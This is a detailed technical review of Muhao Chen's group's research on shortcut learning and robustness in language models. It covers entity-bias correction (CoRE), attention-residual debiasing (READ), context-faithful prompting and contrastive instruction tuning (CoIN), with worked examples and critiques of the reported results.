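# Muhao Chen's research on shortcut learning and robustness in language models

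## What a shortcut is, and how entity names become one

Muhao Chen is a computer scientist who works on the robustness and safety of language models. He moved from the University of Southern California to the University of California, Davis, in 2023. Chen (2025), in *Research Statement*, describes robustness as a problem of faithfulness, because a model that should extract what a passage describes often guesses instead from pretraining knowledge or regularities in how people annotated the data. He aims to find and remove such shortcuts, eventually without anyone having to specify them beforehand. The statement covers DPoE, a defence against poisoned training data, under a separate heading on safety. Its 79 references include neither READ, which removes shortcuts from a model's attention, nor CoIN, which trains a model to answer alike however a user words an instruction, so treating all of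 these as one line of work goes a little beyond Chen's own account.

A shortcut is a superficial cue that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine the right answer. It relies on a spurious correlation, a statistical link between a feature and a label that comes from how the data were made and does not hold elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) lists some common sources, including particular words, the overlap between two passages, the position of the answer and the style of the text. Chen's group has most closely studied entity bias, a model's tendency to infer a fact from the names in a sentence instead of from the words around them.

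An ordinary test set can't expose a shortcut because it usually comes from the same source as the training set, so the cue works there too. Such data are in-distribution, meaning that inputs $X$ and labels $Y$ are related as they were in training, $P_{train}(X,Y) = P_{test}(X,Y)$. In out-of-distribution (OOD) data, these distributions differ. The OOD data useful for studying shortcuts are those in which the training set's regularities are absent or reversed. Du and colleagues cite an accuracy loss of more than 20% when BERT-base, a standard language model of the time, is tested on OOD data instead of in-distribution data.

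"Robustness" can also mean that a model gives the same answer when someone paraphrases, misspells or pads an input without changing its meaning. Shortcuts can damage this too, but the two properties need separate tests. A classifier that maps the word "nobody" to the label "contradiction" will give the same answer for any paraphrase that keeps the word, but it will fail on data where "nobody" appears in true statements.

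That classifier is only slightly exaggerated. In natural language inference, a model has to decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. Doing this properly requires reading the premise. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, trained a small classifier on the hypotheses alone. It scored 61.6%, against 89.4% for the same architecture with both sentences and 33.3% for always choosing one label. The dataset, SNLI, consists of image captions for which crowd workers wrote hypotheses to fit each label, and the easiest way to contradict a caption is to negate it. In the training set, "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times with the label "contradiction" and never with another label.

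The 61.6% measures how much the hypotheses alone reveal about the label. To test whether the two-sentence classifier uses that information, Román Jaimes had a language model edit premises so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. The classifier got both versions right in only 63.5% of pairs. With 89.4% accuracy and independent errors, it would have got both right in about 80%.

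### CoRE: subtracting what the names predict

Relation extraction is the task of identifying the relation between two entities in a sentence. A system should extract the relation "parents" from "Mary gave birth to Jerry", whatever the two names are. The output often goes into knowledge graphs. Chen writes in *Robust, Generalizable and Minimally Supervised Knowledge Acquisition* that building even a medium-sized knowledge graph by hand costs tens of millions of dollars. An extractor is not useful for this work if it fills the graph with facts associated with the names, regardless of what the documents contain.

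Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Should We Rely on Entity Mentions for Relation Extraction?*, proposed a correction called CoRE that works on an already trained extractor. They start from a causal graph with three variables: the input text $X$, the entity names $E$ and the prediction $Y$. An arrow runs from $X$ to $E$, since the names come out of the text, and both $X$ and $E$ have arrows to $Y$. Entity bias travels along the arrow from $E$ to $Y$. To isolate it, Wang and colleagues run the model a second time with every word masked except the two names. A third run, with the names masked as well, gives the model's general preference among labels, which comes largely from how often each occurred in training. CoRE subtracts both from the original scores:

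$$Y_{\text{final}} = Y_x - \lambda_1 Y_{\text{names only}} - \lambda_2 Y_{\text{blank}}$$

The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ come from a search over validation data, between −2 and 2 in steps of 0.1, and then stay fixed for all test sentences. (The range includes negative values, at which the formula would add the names' influence instead of removing it. So the search settles the direction of the correction as well as its size.)

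Take the sentence "Maria Lopez works at Duke University", with invented scores and with $\lambda_1 = 0.5$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.2$:

| Input to the model | schools_attended | employee_of | no_relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 4.0 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| Names only | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Blank | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| After subtraction | 2.46 | 2.92 | −0.15 |

A university's name suggests a student, so the uncorrected model scores the wrong relation, "schools_attended", 0.4 higher than "employee_of". The subtraction lowers "schools_attended" by 1.54 and "employee_of" by only 0.68, which reverses the order. But this difference of 0.86 depends only on the names and the weights, so it would be the same for the sentence "Maria Lopez graduated from Duke University". There "schools_attended" would be the right answer, and it would stay ahead only if it led by more than 0.86 on the full sentence.

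Wang and colleagues tested how much a strong extractor based on the language model RoBERTa relies on names. They took test sentences to which it had assigned the relation "title", "employee_of" or "origin", and compared its predictions from the full sentence with those from the names alone. For each relation, the top prediction was the same in over half of the cases. In one of their examples, a woman called Bibi refuses demands that she convert to Islam. The extractor predicts that her religion is Islam, both from the full sentence and from the two names alone, but predicts "no_relation" when CoRE is applied.

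This kind of agreement is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, though. The second entity in a "title" relation is a job title, so few other relations fit a person's name paired with "spokesman". A prediction based on that information still counts as bias in the names-only run.

The main benchmark is TACRED, which has 42 labels. Scores are in F1, the harmonic mean of precision (how many extracted relations are correct) and recall (how many true relations the system finds). The macro version averages over labels so that rare relations count as much as common ones. On the full test set, CoRE raised the score of LUKE, a language model with special components for entities, from 58.8 to 61.7. Without the names-only term the score was 59.5, so that term accounts for most of the gain. The RoBERTa extractor gained 1.3 points with CoRE. On a harder subset, CoRE raised LUKE's score from 51.9 to 69.3.

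Much of the 17.4-point jump comes from how Wang and colleagues chose the subset. They kept only the test sentences where the names-only prediction differs from the correct label, and the names-only prediction is what CoRE subtracts. On every remaining sentence, the label that the names favour most, and that CoRE therefore penalises most, is wrong. They removed the sentences where CoRE would have penalised the correct label most, so of the two sentences about Duke, the subset would keep "works at" and drop "graduated from".

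This shows up in the scores. With CoRE, LUKE scores higher on the supposedly hard subset (69.3) than on the full test (61.7). So does the RoBERTa extractor (73.6 against 64.4), and both models show the same pattern on Re-TACRED, a relabelled version of the benchmark. Macro-F1 scores on different mixes of sentences aren't strictly comparable, but a subset that is easier than the full test in all four cases is not hard for CoRE. The subset does establish that subtraction helps when the names mislead. The 2.9-point gain on the full test, where names often indicate the correct relation, is a better estimate of the net benefit.

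### Other cues, and a repair in the training data

Names are one cue among several. Entity typing is the task of labelling a phrase in a sentence with what it refers to, and Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Does Your Model Classify Entities Reasonably?*, a study from Chen's group, found six biases in it:

- Mention-context bias: the model labels the phrase and neglects the sentence, so that "fire" in a report of a shooting comes out as burning.
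- Lexical overlap: the model copies a word of the phrase into the label, as with "day" for "next day".
- Named entity bias: a famous name brings its usual labels along.
- Pronoun bias: typing works for "her" and fails when an actual name replaces it.
- Dependency bias: "car spoilers" gets the label "car".
- Overgeneralization: common labels win by default. One model, given an empty sentence, predicted "person" with probability 0.992.

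Their remedy is counterfactual data augmentation. For four of the biases (all but mention-context and overgeneralization), they generate an altered copy of a training sentence in which the cue no longer works, for instance by replacing a famous name with an obscure one of the same type, and train on both versions. This raised the F1 score of MLMET, the strongest model they studied, from 47.4 to 53.0 on a debiased test set and from 48.7 to 48.9 on the original one. The debiased test set was built the same way as the extra training data, which gives the method some advantage. Subtracting the bias at inference, as CoRE does, slightly lowered MLMET's score on the debiased test set, from 47.4 to 46.8.

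### When a name is legitimate evidence

Hiding entity names to prevent entity bias also removes information the model needs. LUKE's score on TACRED (measured here in micro-F1, which pools all sentences) falls from 72.7 to 21.3 when both the names and the types of the entities are masked. A name shows what kind of entity the sentence is about, and without that information nobody could tell "born in city" from "born in country". A name also leads the model to recall particular facts from pretraining, such as who founded Microsoft. Those facts are legitimate evidence when a user asks who founded Microsoft, but they should not influence the answer when the user asks what a given passage states.

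Wang, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models*, tried to keep the type and discard the individual. In causal terms they want the prediction averaged over the entities that might have stood in the sentence,

$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_E P(Y \mid X, E)\,P(E),$$

and they approximate it at the input layer, where a model represents each token as a vector called an embedding. For every token in a name they find the three tokens with the closest embeddings and form the convex hull, meaning all weighted averages of the four vectors. During training they replace the token's vector with a random point from the hull, and at test time with its centre. "Bill Gates" becomes something between Gates, Steve Jobs and Jeff Bezos, still recognisably a business figure but no longer tied so closely to one company.

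Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?* using EntRED, a challenge set (an out-of-distribution test built so that a known shortcut gives wrong answers). They made EntRED from TACRED by replacing the names of people and organisations with random names of the same type, drawn from a list of over 900,000. If the model still answered correctly, they swapped the names again, up to 200 times. LUKE's score dropped from 72.7 to 45.0, but because of the repeated swapping, this drop is closer to a worst case than to the effect of a typical new name.

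The hull method raised RoBERTa's score on EntRED from 62.3 to 68.0 and lowered its TACRED score by 0.3 points. Training with randomly substituted names reached 65.8 on EntRED. Adding entity types to the input brought the unmodified model to 68.9, more than the hull method achieved without them. Combining the two reached 71.8, so the neighbours contribute something beyond the type.

The papers disagree about CoRE. In the study that introduced EntRED, CoRE lifted LUKE from 45.0 to 61.7. In the causal study it scored 61.2, below the 62.3 of no debiasing at all. The explanation offered there is that CoRE suits scoring that weights all relations equally, and that its weights came from validation data with the familiar names. Entity types may matter too. CoRE uses them, where available, to rule out impossible relations, and the causal study withheld them in its main comparison. Giving LUKE the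 types along with the names was enough to reach 61.2 on EntRED with no subtraction. (They can't be the whole story, since the RoBERTa extractor already had types as input and CoRE still added 14.9 points.)

The test sets also seem to differ. A RoBERTa extractor with typed input scores 74.6 on TACRED in both papers, but on EntRED it scores 49.3 in one and 68.9 in the other. It is still unclear how much CoRE helps with unfamiliar names.

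### From retraining to prompting

None of these methods works on a model that users can reach only through a prompt. For such models, Wang and colleagues' causal study replaces each name with a placeholder and defines it in the prompt, as in "Assume subject_entity can be any of Bill Gates, Jeff Bezos, and Steve Jobs". Given the sentence "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99", GPT-3.5 answered that Gates was Microsoft's founder, but with placeholders it answered "visitor". When the definitions were left out, reliance on memorised answers fell to zero, but F1 also fell from 71.8 to 37.9.

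In *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), including Chen, changed the question instead of the names. They presented the passage as a narrator's statement ("Bob said…") and asked for the answer in Bob's opinion, reasoning that general knowledge is little help in working out what Bob thinks. They also added worked examples to the prompt with deliberately false facts, which can only be answered correctly by copying from the passage.

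The measure is the memorization ratio, $M_R = p_o/(p_o + p_s)$, where $p_o$ is how often the model returns the original answer, which it knows from training, and $p_s$ is how often it returns the one substituted in the passage. For GPT-3.5 on reading comprehension, the ratio was 35.2% with a plain prompt and 9.1% with the narrator and an added instruction. The false-fact examples lowered it to 3.0%. Ordinary, true examples raised it to 53.3%, presumably because the passage and memory agree in them, so the model can ignore the passage and still answer correctly.

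Zhou and colleagues also tested whether models decline to answer when the passage doesn't contain the answer. GPT-3.5 declined in 30.6% of such cases with the plain prompt and 87.8% with the best zero-shot prompt, though on only about 50 questions. This approach assumes that the passage is reliable, because a prompt that makes a model follow its context will also make it follow a context that is wrong.

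### Shortcuts in current models

Current models do far better when a text directly contradicts what they remember. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) wrote short texts about people who share a name with one of 995 public figures but have a different job, age and country. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna never chose the remembered label over the stated one. The prompt told the models to use only the text, so this test was easier than the one GPT-3.5 failed with a plain prompt.

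When the text left out the attribute, for instance by mentioning only that the person had joined a choir, GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the celebrity's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often than it did for a made-up name in the same text, and the celebrity's age bracket 14.9 points more often. Of these unsupported labels, 98.6% were true of the famous namesake, so nearly all of them would pass a fact-check. An instruction offering a bonus for specific answers raised the rate by 12.4 points. Replacing the name with a neutral placeholder removed the effect, as did one sentence reminding the model that the person may share a celebrity's name, though both made gender labelling somewhat worse. Masking removes the information a name carries, which is why it fails in relation extraction but works here, where the correct answer is that the text doesn't settle the matter and the name can't improve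 on that answer.

Other cues have nothing to do with names. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models contexts containing contradictory evidence and found that the models consistently preferred the evidence that appeared earlier. This is a version of the position cue that Du and colleagues had listed for much smaller models.

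Reinforcement learning can also teach a model shortcuts for choosing actions. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents that could run web searches or Python code on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. They attached an irrelevant tag, such as a mock web-index label, to every factual question. When that label later appeared on grade-school mathematics problems, the agent searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the label. Accuracy barely changed (83.0% with the label, 84.4% without), so a test of final answers alone would have missed the extra searches.

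The effect appeared only for search, which the agent had learned to use well. Tags suggesting code, which were attached to the mathematics problems, had no comparable effect, and the agent had made little progress on those problems in training. The set-up is artificial because the tag matched the type of question perfectly, which will rarely happen in real training data. Yang and colleagues almost eliminated the habit by having a second language model judge whether each tool call was necessary and deducting reward when it wasn't.

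## Removing shortcuts of unknown form from attention

CoRE depends on knowing in advance that names are the shortcut. For most training sets nobody has a full list of shortcuts, and *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives a reason to doubt that anyone could complete one. In its toy training set for sentiment, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still fit the data by memorising word pairs, and it will then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". If the pairs are balanced too, the same problem arises with longer phrases, and balancing every combination of words leaves a model nothing to learn.

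Relying on a partial list of shortcuts can also hurt performance. *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models (2025)* tests Razor, a debiasing method that relies on prior knowledge of the bias, and finds that it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on one challenge set.

Researchers therefore distinguish known from unknown bias. For a known bias, they train an auxiliary "biased model" on features that a person has picked out, such as how many words two sentences share. For an unknown bias, they train the biased model on the same inputs as any other model, without identifying the shortcuts in advance. They usually limit it to few parameters, little data or a short training run. They assume that shortcuts are easier to learn than the task, so a model limited in this way will learn mostly shortcuts.

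### Multiplying two models' predictions

A product of experts (PoE) uses the biased model to change what a second model, the main model, learns. For each label $c$, it multiplies the probabilities $p_b$ from the biased model and $p_m$ from the main model, then rescales the results to sum to one:

$$p_e(c) = \frac{p_b(c)\,p_m(c)}{\sum_{k} p_b(k)\,p_m(k)}$$

Training minimises $-\log p_e(y)$, where $y$ is the correct label. If $z_c$ is the main model's raw score for label $c$, so that $p_m(c)$ is proportional to $e^{z_c}$, this loss is

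$$-\log p_e(y) = -z_y - \log p_b(y) + \log \sum_k p_b(k)\,e^{z_k},$$

and its derivative with respect to $z_y$ is $p_e(y) - 1$. Each training step therefore pushes up the correct label's score with a strength of $1 - p_e(y)$. In ordinary training the strength would be $1 - p_m(y)$.

Suppose the main model is still unsure and gives three labels the probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), with the correct label first:

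| Biased model's prediction | Product for the correct label | Training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | 0.07 | 0.93 |

In the second row the products are 0.36, 0.015 and 0.015, and 0.36 is 92% of their sum. The biased model already accounts for this example, so the main model learns almost nothing from it. A uniform prediction leaves training as it was. When the biased model is confidently wrong, the signal grows, so the main model learns most from the examples on which the shortcut fails. At the end of training the designers keep only the main model. CoRE subtracts a biased prediction from a finished model, whereas PoE supplies one during training so that the main model has less reason to learn it. (Chen's group later used PoE against poisoned training data too.)

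The method's weakness is that a prediction of 0.90 from the biased model shrinks the main model's signal just as much when it comes from legitimate evidence as when it comes from a shortcut. The designer can prevent this by restricting the biased model's input if the bias is known, but with an unknown bias, the method depends on the biased model having learned little besides shortcuts.

### How READ works

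*Robust Natural Language Understanding with Residual Attention Debiasing* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Chen's group, builds READ on one-stage PoE, a variant that trains a biased model and a main model at the same time. The two models share the bottom layers of one network. The biased model has a classifier directly on top of those layers, while the main model continues through the remaining layers to its own classifier. PoE corrects only the final predictions, so any shortcut in the shared layers stays available to the main model. Wang and colleagues wanted to correct the shared layers as well, and chose to do so through attention.

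Attention is the set of weights that determine how much each token in a Transformer such as BERT contributes to the representation of another. Each layer computes three vectors for every token, called the query, the key and the value. It compares a token's query with all the keys to get the attention weights, then averages all the values using those weights to get the token's new representation. BERT classifies a text from the representation of a special token at its start. If that token attends mainly to the words that two sentences share, the classifier must rely mainly on word overlap.

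READ changes the shared layers as follows:

1. Each layer gets two sets of query and key weights, one per model. These produce two attention distributions, $a_b$ for the biased model and $a_m$ for the main model. Both models use the same inputs and value weights, so the two distributions apply to the same vectors and can meaningfully be averaged.
2. The biased model makes its prediction $p_b$ using $a_b$.
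3. During training, the main model makes its prediction $p_m$ using a mixture, $a_e = (1-\alpha)\,a_m + \alpha\,a_b$, with $\alpha = 0.1$.
4. PoE combines $p_b$ and $p_m$ into $p_e$. The total loss over a batch $B$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \big[\log p_e(y_i|x_i) + \log p_b(y_i|x_i)\big].$$

5. The first term treats $p_b$ and $a_b$ as constants, so only the second term trains the biased model's own attention and classifier. Without this block, the first term would also train the biased model on whatever the main model found difficult, including the examples on which a shortcut ought to fail.
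6. At inference, READ drops the biased parts and uses $a_m$ and $p_m$ alone.

The main attention thus learns a residual, the part of the mixture that the biased attention does not supply. Suppose that fitting the training data takes equal attention to two groups of tokens, (0.50, 0.50), and the biased attention is (0.80, 0.20). With $\alpha = 0.1$, solving the mixture for $a_m$ gives (0.47, 0.53), a correction of only about three percentage points even though the biased attention is so lopsided.

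Since PoE multiplies predictions, it might seem natural to multiply attention too. Wang and colleagues tried this and found that it made training unstable. They illustrate the problem in a footnote with two candidates, an ensemble distribution of $(10^{-8},\, 1-10^{-8})$ and a biased one of $(10^{-6},\, 1-10^{-6})$. If the ensemble is a product, the main distribution has to be proportional to the quotient:

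$$p_m \propto \left(\frac{10^{-8}}{10^{-6}},\ \frac{1-10^{-8}}{1-10^{-6}}\right) \approx (0.01,\ 1), \qquad \text{so}\quad p_m \approx (0.01,\ 0.99).$$

According to the footnote, the division gives (0.99, 0.01) and so makes a nearly certain candidate unlikely. With these inputs it doesn't, and the two entries seem to have been swapped. The printed result would be right if the ensemble and biased distributions were exchanged. The quotient for the first candidate would then be 100, and the main attention would have to put 99% of its weight on a token that both other distributions practically ignore. So the worry about multiplication is sound even though the example is wrong. Averaging avoids the problem, since with the same exchanged inputs the main attention to that token is about $10^{-6}$.

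### Gains and costs

Wang and colleagues trained BERT-base on three tasks and tested it on a challenge set for each:

- Natural language inference, with the dataset MNLI for training and HANS as the challenge set. As *Lost in Inference (2024)* describes, the makers of HANS generated its sentences from templates so that overlap between premise and hypothesis would not give away the answer. "The lawyer thanked the doctor", for instance, does not entail "The doctor thanked the lawyer". Answering "entailment" every time scores 50%.
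- Fact verification, with FEVER for training and FEVER-Symmetric as the challenge set. FEVER-Symmetric pairs each claim with evidence for it and evidence against it, so the wording of the claim alone is useless.
- Paraphrase identification, with question pairs from the website Quora (QQP) for training and PAWS as the challenge set. PAWS contains pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning, such as "Can a dog catch a cold from a cat?" and "Can a cat catch a cold from a dog?"

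They used the same settings for all three tasks, averaged five runs, and chose checkpoints by their accuracy on in-distribution data. Choosing them on the challenge set would have let information about the shortcut into training. The scores below are accuracies, except for QQP and PAWS, where they are F1.

| Test set | BERT | READ | READ's ensemble prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.8 | 79.6 | 83.6 |
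| HANS | 60.2 | 73.1 | 64.8 |
| FEVER | 87.0 | 79.2 | 84.3 |
| FEVER-Symmetric | 57.7 | 68.7 | 55.3 |
| QQP | 88.4 | 84.5 | 87.7 |
| PAWS | 44.0 | 46.7 | 44.8 |

The gains on HANS and FEVER-Symmetric are large compared with the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.7 and 2.1). The PAWS gain of 2.7 points is much less impressive because its standard deviation is 1.7, the test set has only 677 pairs, and the best earlier method in the comparison is 0.6 points behind.

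READ makes these gains but loses 5.2 points on MNLI, 7.8 on FEVER and 3.9 on QQP. It would beat plain BERT on a mixture of ordinary MNLI pairs and HANS pairs only if more than about 29% of the pairs came from HANS. For FEVER, the break-even share is about 41%. Real inputs are unlikely to be that adversarial, but someone who cares most about the worst cases might still accept these losses.

Wang and colleagues consider the trade-off inherent, because the best classifier for in-distribution data uses features that a robust one should ignore. They add that anyone who puts in-distribution accuracy first can use the ensemble prediction $p_e$ instead of $p_m$ without further training. But in the last column of the table, the ensemble prediction keeps only 4.6 of the 12.9 points gained on HANS and 0.8 of the 2.7 on PAWS. On FEVER it is worse than plain BERT on both test sets, so a user who wants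 in-distribution accuracy there would do better without READ. These results are roughly what one should expect, because $p_e$ puts back the biased prediction that training was meant to keep out.

### Whether attention explains the gain

To see whether READ changed attention as intended, Wang and colleagues measured how much the special first token attends to each word on PAWS. On average, BERT gave words that occur in only one of the two questions 0.25 percentage points less attention than words that occur in both, while READ gave them 0.27 points more. The pattern held for both duplicate and non-duplicate pairs.

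The shift is small and comes from the challenge set on which READ helped least. It also can't help with a pair like the dog and the cat above, where both questions contain the same words in a different order. Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the dispute, citing two opposing 2019 papers, *Attention is not Explanation* and *Attention is not not Explanation*, and treat attention as a useful clue. But READ trains the attention weights directly, so they were likely to change whether or not that change caused the better answers.

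A stronger test would be to train the same network with PoE but without the attention residual. The closest comparison in the results is End2End, the earlier one-stage PoE method on which READ builds. End2End scored 71.2 on HANS and 63.8 on FEVER-Symmetric, 1.9 and 4.9 points below READ. It scored 83.2 on MNLI and 86.9 on FEVER, 3.6 and 7.7 points above READ. End2End also reweights examples and adds noise to the representations, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attention residual. Still, it suggests that PoE could already achieve most of READ's gain on HANS, and that the attention step may account for much of the in-distribution loss.

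### Does the biased model have to be weak?

READ did best when the two models shared few layers, which keeps the biased model small. But when they shared all twelve of BERT's layers, READ still improved on BERT on HANS and PAWS, and its HANS score was close to the best earlier method's. A biased model as large as the main one can evidently still learn shortcuts. This makes sense because it is an ordinary classifier trained on the original data, the kind of model that picks up shortcuts.

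Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, found much the same with a different method, InterpoLL. They treat a training example as one where the shortcut fails if an auxiliary model misclassifies it. HANS accuracy was 75.6% with a tiny auxiliary model, 75.2% with BERT-base and 74.8% with BERT-large.

What the biased model learns may matter more than its size. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, compared biased models that chose among all the labels at once with ones that each answered a yes-or-no question such as "contradiction or not?". The first kind became confident on shortcut examples more slowly and learned legitimate features sooner. A biased model should do the opposite, so they trained one yes-or-no classifier per label and combined these in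 a PoE. The resulting main model scored 72.6% on HANS, the average of 93.5% on pairs where the premise entails the hypothesis and 51.8% on pairs where it doesn't. It therefore still failed on nearly half of the cases in which word overlap misleads.

### What later methods changed

Most later work, including the main comparisons on BERT-base, leaves out READ, so comparing it with other methods means combining results from separate papers. Two of these are *DBR* (2025), which adds a regularization term to training, and *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), which uses PoE with shortcuts that a program found.

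| Method | MNLI | HANS | HANS with plain BERT, same paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| READ | 79.6 | 73.1 | 60.2 |
| Bias experts (Jeon and colleagues) | 82.7 | 72.6 | 62.4 |
| DBR, soft mask | 84.5 | 68.6 | 62.4 |
| InterpoLL (Korakakis and colleagues) | 84.6 | 75.6 | 62.4 |
| PoE (Ravuru and Srivastava) | 83.7 | 63.8 | 52.4 |

The last column shows why comparing gains can be misleading. PoE, in the bottom row, improved by 11.4 points, almost as much as READ, but ended more than nine points lower. Results on the other challenge sets are even harder to compare. FEVER-Symmetric has two versions, on which plain BERT scores 55.1% and 63.1% in the DBR comparison. READ used the first, while Jeon and colleagues' baseline of 63.1% suggests they used the second. On PAWS, READ's score is an F1 score, while most of the others are accuracies.

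InterpoLL nevertheless lost only 0.3 points in-distribution on MNLI, 0.6 on FEVER and 0.4 on QQP, which is hard to reconcile with an inherent trade-off as large as the one READ shows. During training, InterpoLL takes the internal representation of an example where the shortcut works and mixes in the representation of another example with the same label where the shortcut fails, with a weight of up to one half. The main model still learns from every example, whereas under PoE it learns almost nothing from those the biased model gets right.

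Korakakis and colleagues also provide some support for the reasoning behind READ. They measured how easily a separate classifier could recover shortcut features from a model's representations, with higher scores meaning easier recovery. Word overlap scored 2.9 after ordinary training and 3.9 after PoE. A model can thus stop using a shortcut in its predictions while encoding it more clearly in its representations, which is the problem Wang and colleagues had raised about shared layers. Korakakis and colleagues did not test READ, so it is unclear whether READ solves this problem.

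Attention is only one place to intervene in a network. Sae Lim, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Natural Language Understanding*, improved robustness by masking particular neurons or updating particular blocks of weights. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, studied newer models, two sizes of Qwen2.5 and one of Gemma 3. They took the difference between each model's weights before and after fine-tuning, decomposed it into directions ordered by strength, and deleted the weaker ones. The gap in accuracy between examples where the shortcut works and examples where it fails shrank by 23% to 68%, while accuracy fell by less than two points. The deletion itself needs no retraining and no labels for the shortcut. However, Sun and Troitskii decided how much to delete by measuring that gap on balanced data, and building such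 data requires knowing what the shortcut is.

UNMASK is designed to supply that knowledge automatically. A language model proposes surface patterns as small true-or-false programs, and a statistical filter keeps those that predict a label on two separate parts of the data. The system then edits each pattern out of real examples and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. On MNLI, ten patterns passed the filter, including word overlap and negation, and BERT relied on nine of them. The exception was a premise with "always" or "every" followed by a hypothesis with "never" or "no", even though this pattern is strongly associated with contradiction. So a statistical link in the data doesn't prove that a model uses the shortcut. UNMASK can only find patterns that a short program can test for, so it misses shortcuts based on topic or style.

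Someone who has identified a shortcut can correct for it without changing the model. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) use a second model to rewrite each input so that the shortcut's value changes, then average the predictions over the versions. They prove that the best predictor unaffected by the shortcut is a weighted average of this kind. However, the right weights depend on the training data, and users of a finished model generally can't work them out.

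Better pretraining has also made READ less necessary on its own benchmark. Ravuru and Srivastava's RoBERTa-base model scored 74.5% on HANS without debiasing, slightly more than READ achieved with BERT. But on a toxic-comment detection test, where the shortcut is the mention of a demographic group, a RoBERTa-base model scored only 55.7% on its worst group, compared with 59.0% for BERT.

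## Making answers independent of how an instruction is worded

CoRE and READ target cues that predict a label. A typo in an instruction predicts nothing, because it is as likely to occur with one answer as with another. A biased model trained on typos would have nothing to learn, and a product of experts would have nothing to remove, yet the typo may still change the main model's answer. The goal here is invariance to wording: for instructions $I$ and $I^+$ with the same meaning, a model $f$ should satisfy

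$$f(I, x) = f(I^+, x)$$

for every input $x$. Checking this doesn't require knowing the right answer. But a model that answers "no" to everything passes perfectly, so researchers have to measure accuracy as well.

Instruction tuning, which trains a language model on tasks phrased as instructions so that it follows new ones, does not produce this invariance by itself. Sun, Shaib and Wallace showed this in *Evaluating the Zero-Shot Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2024). They collected 319 new instructions from graduate students and compared them with phrasings that the models had met in training. Average accuracy fell for all five models, by between 2.2 and 5.6 points. In a further test on an 11-billion-parameter model, a familiar instruction for the wrong task worked better on average than a correct instruction in new words. (The wrong instruction did ask for the right output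 format.)

### How CoIN works

*Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Chen's group, presents CoIN, a method that aims to make a model represent equivalent instructions alike. CoIN uses contrastive learning, which pulls the representations of matching items together and pushes those of other items apart. Each item is an instruction with its input and answer. Its representation $h$ is the hidden state of the last token, which is the vector the model computes for that token in its final layer.

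A poster by Yan and colleagues shows an example. The original item has an instruction asking whether one sentence seems accurate given another, followed by two sentences about a lake. CoIN compares it with two others:

- The positive example has the same sentences and answer, but the instruction now begins "Can we conclude that".
- The hard negative repeats the original instruction word for word, with two sentences about journalists and a different answer.

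The model therefore has to treat differently worded instructions as alike and items with identical instructions as different. For an item with positive $h^+$ and negatives $h_j^-$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{ctr} = -\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(h, h^+)/\tau}}{e^{\text{sim}(h, h^+)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{\text{sim}(h, h_j^-)/\tau}},$$

where sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction. The temperature $\tau$ is 0.05, so the division multiplies every difference in similarity by 20. If the positive has a similarity of 0.8 and a single negative has 0.6, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-4}) \approx 0.018$. With the two similarities reversed, it is $\log(1 + e^{4}) \approx 4.02$.

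Yan and colleagues found that the model learned little from negatives from other tasks. Models already represent different tasks very differently, so the loss quickly becomes tiny. If such a negative had a similarity of 0.1 in the example above, the loss would be below one millionth.

CoIN adds the contrastive loss to $\mathcal{L}_{ent}$, the ordinary loss for predicting the answer, so that the model stays able to generate text:

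$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{ent} + \max\left(\lambda, \frac{\mathcal{L}_{ent}}{\mathcal{L}_{ctr}}\right)\mathcal{L}_{ctr}, \qquad \lambda = 1000.$$

The ratio, which training treats as a constant, scales the contrastive term to the size of the ordinary loss. The text describes $\lambda$ as an upper bound on the weight, but the maximum in the printed formula makes it a lower bound. If $\lambda$ is 1,000, $\mathcal{L}_{ent}$ is 0.5 and $\mathcal{L}_{ctr}$ is 0.018, a minimum would give a weight of about 28 and the contrastive term would add 0.5 to the loss, whereas the maximum gives a weight of 1,000 and the term adds 18.

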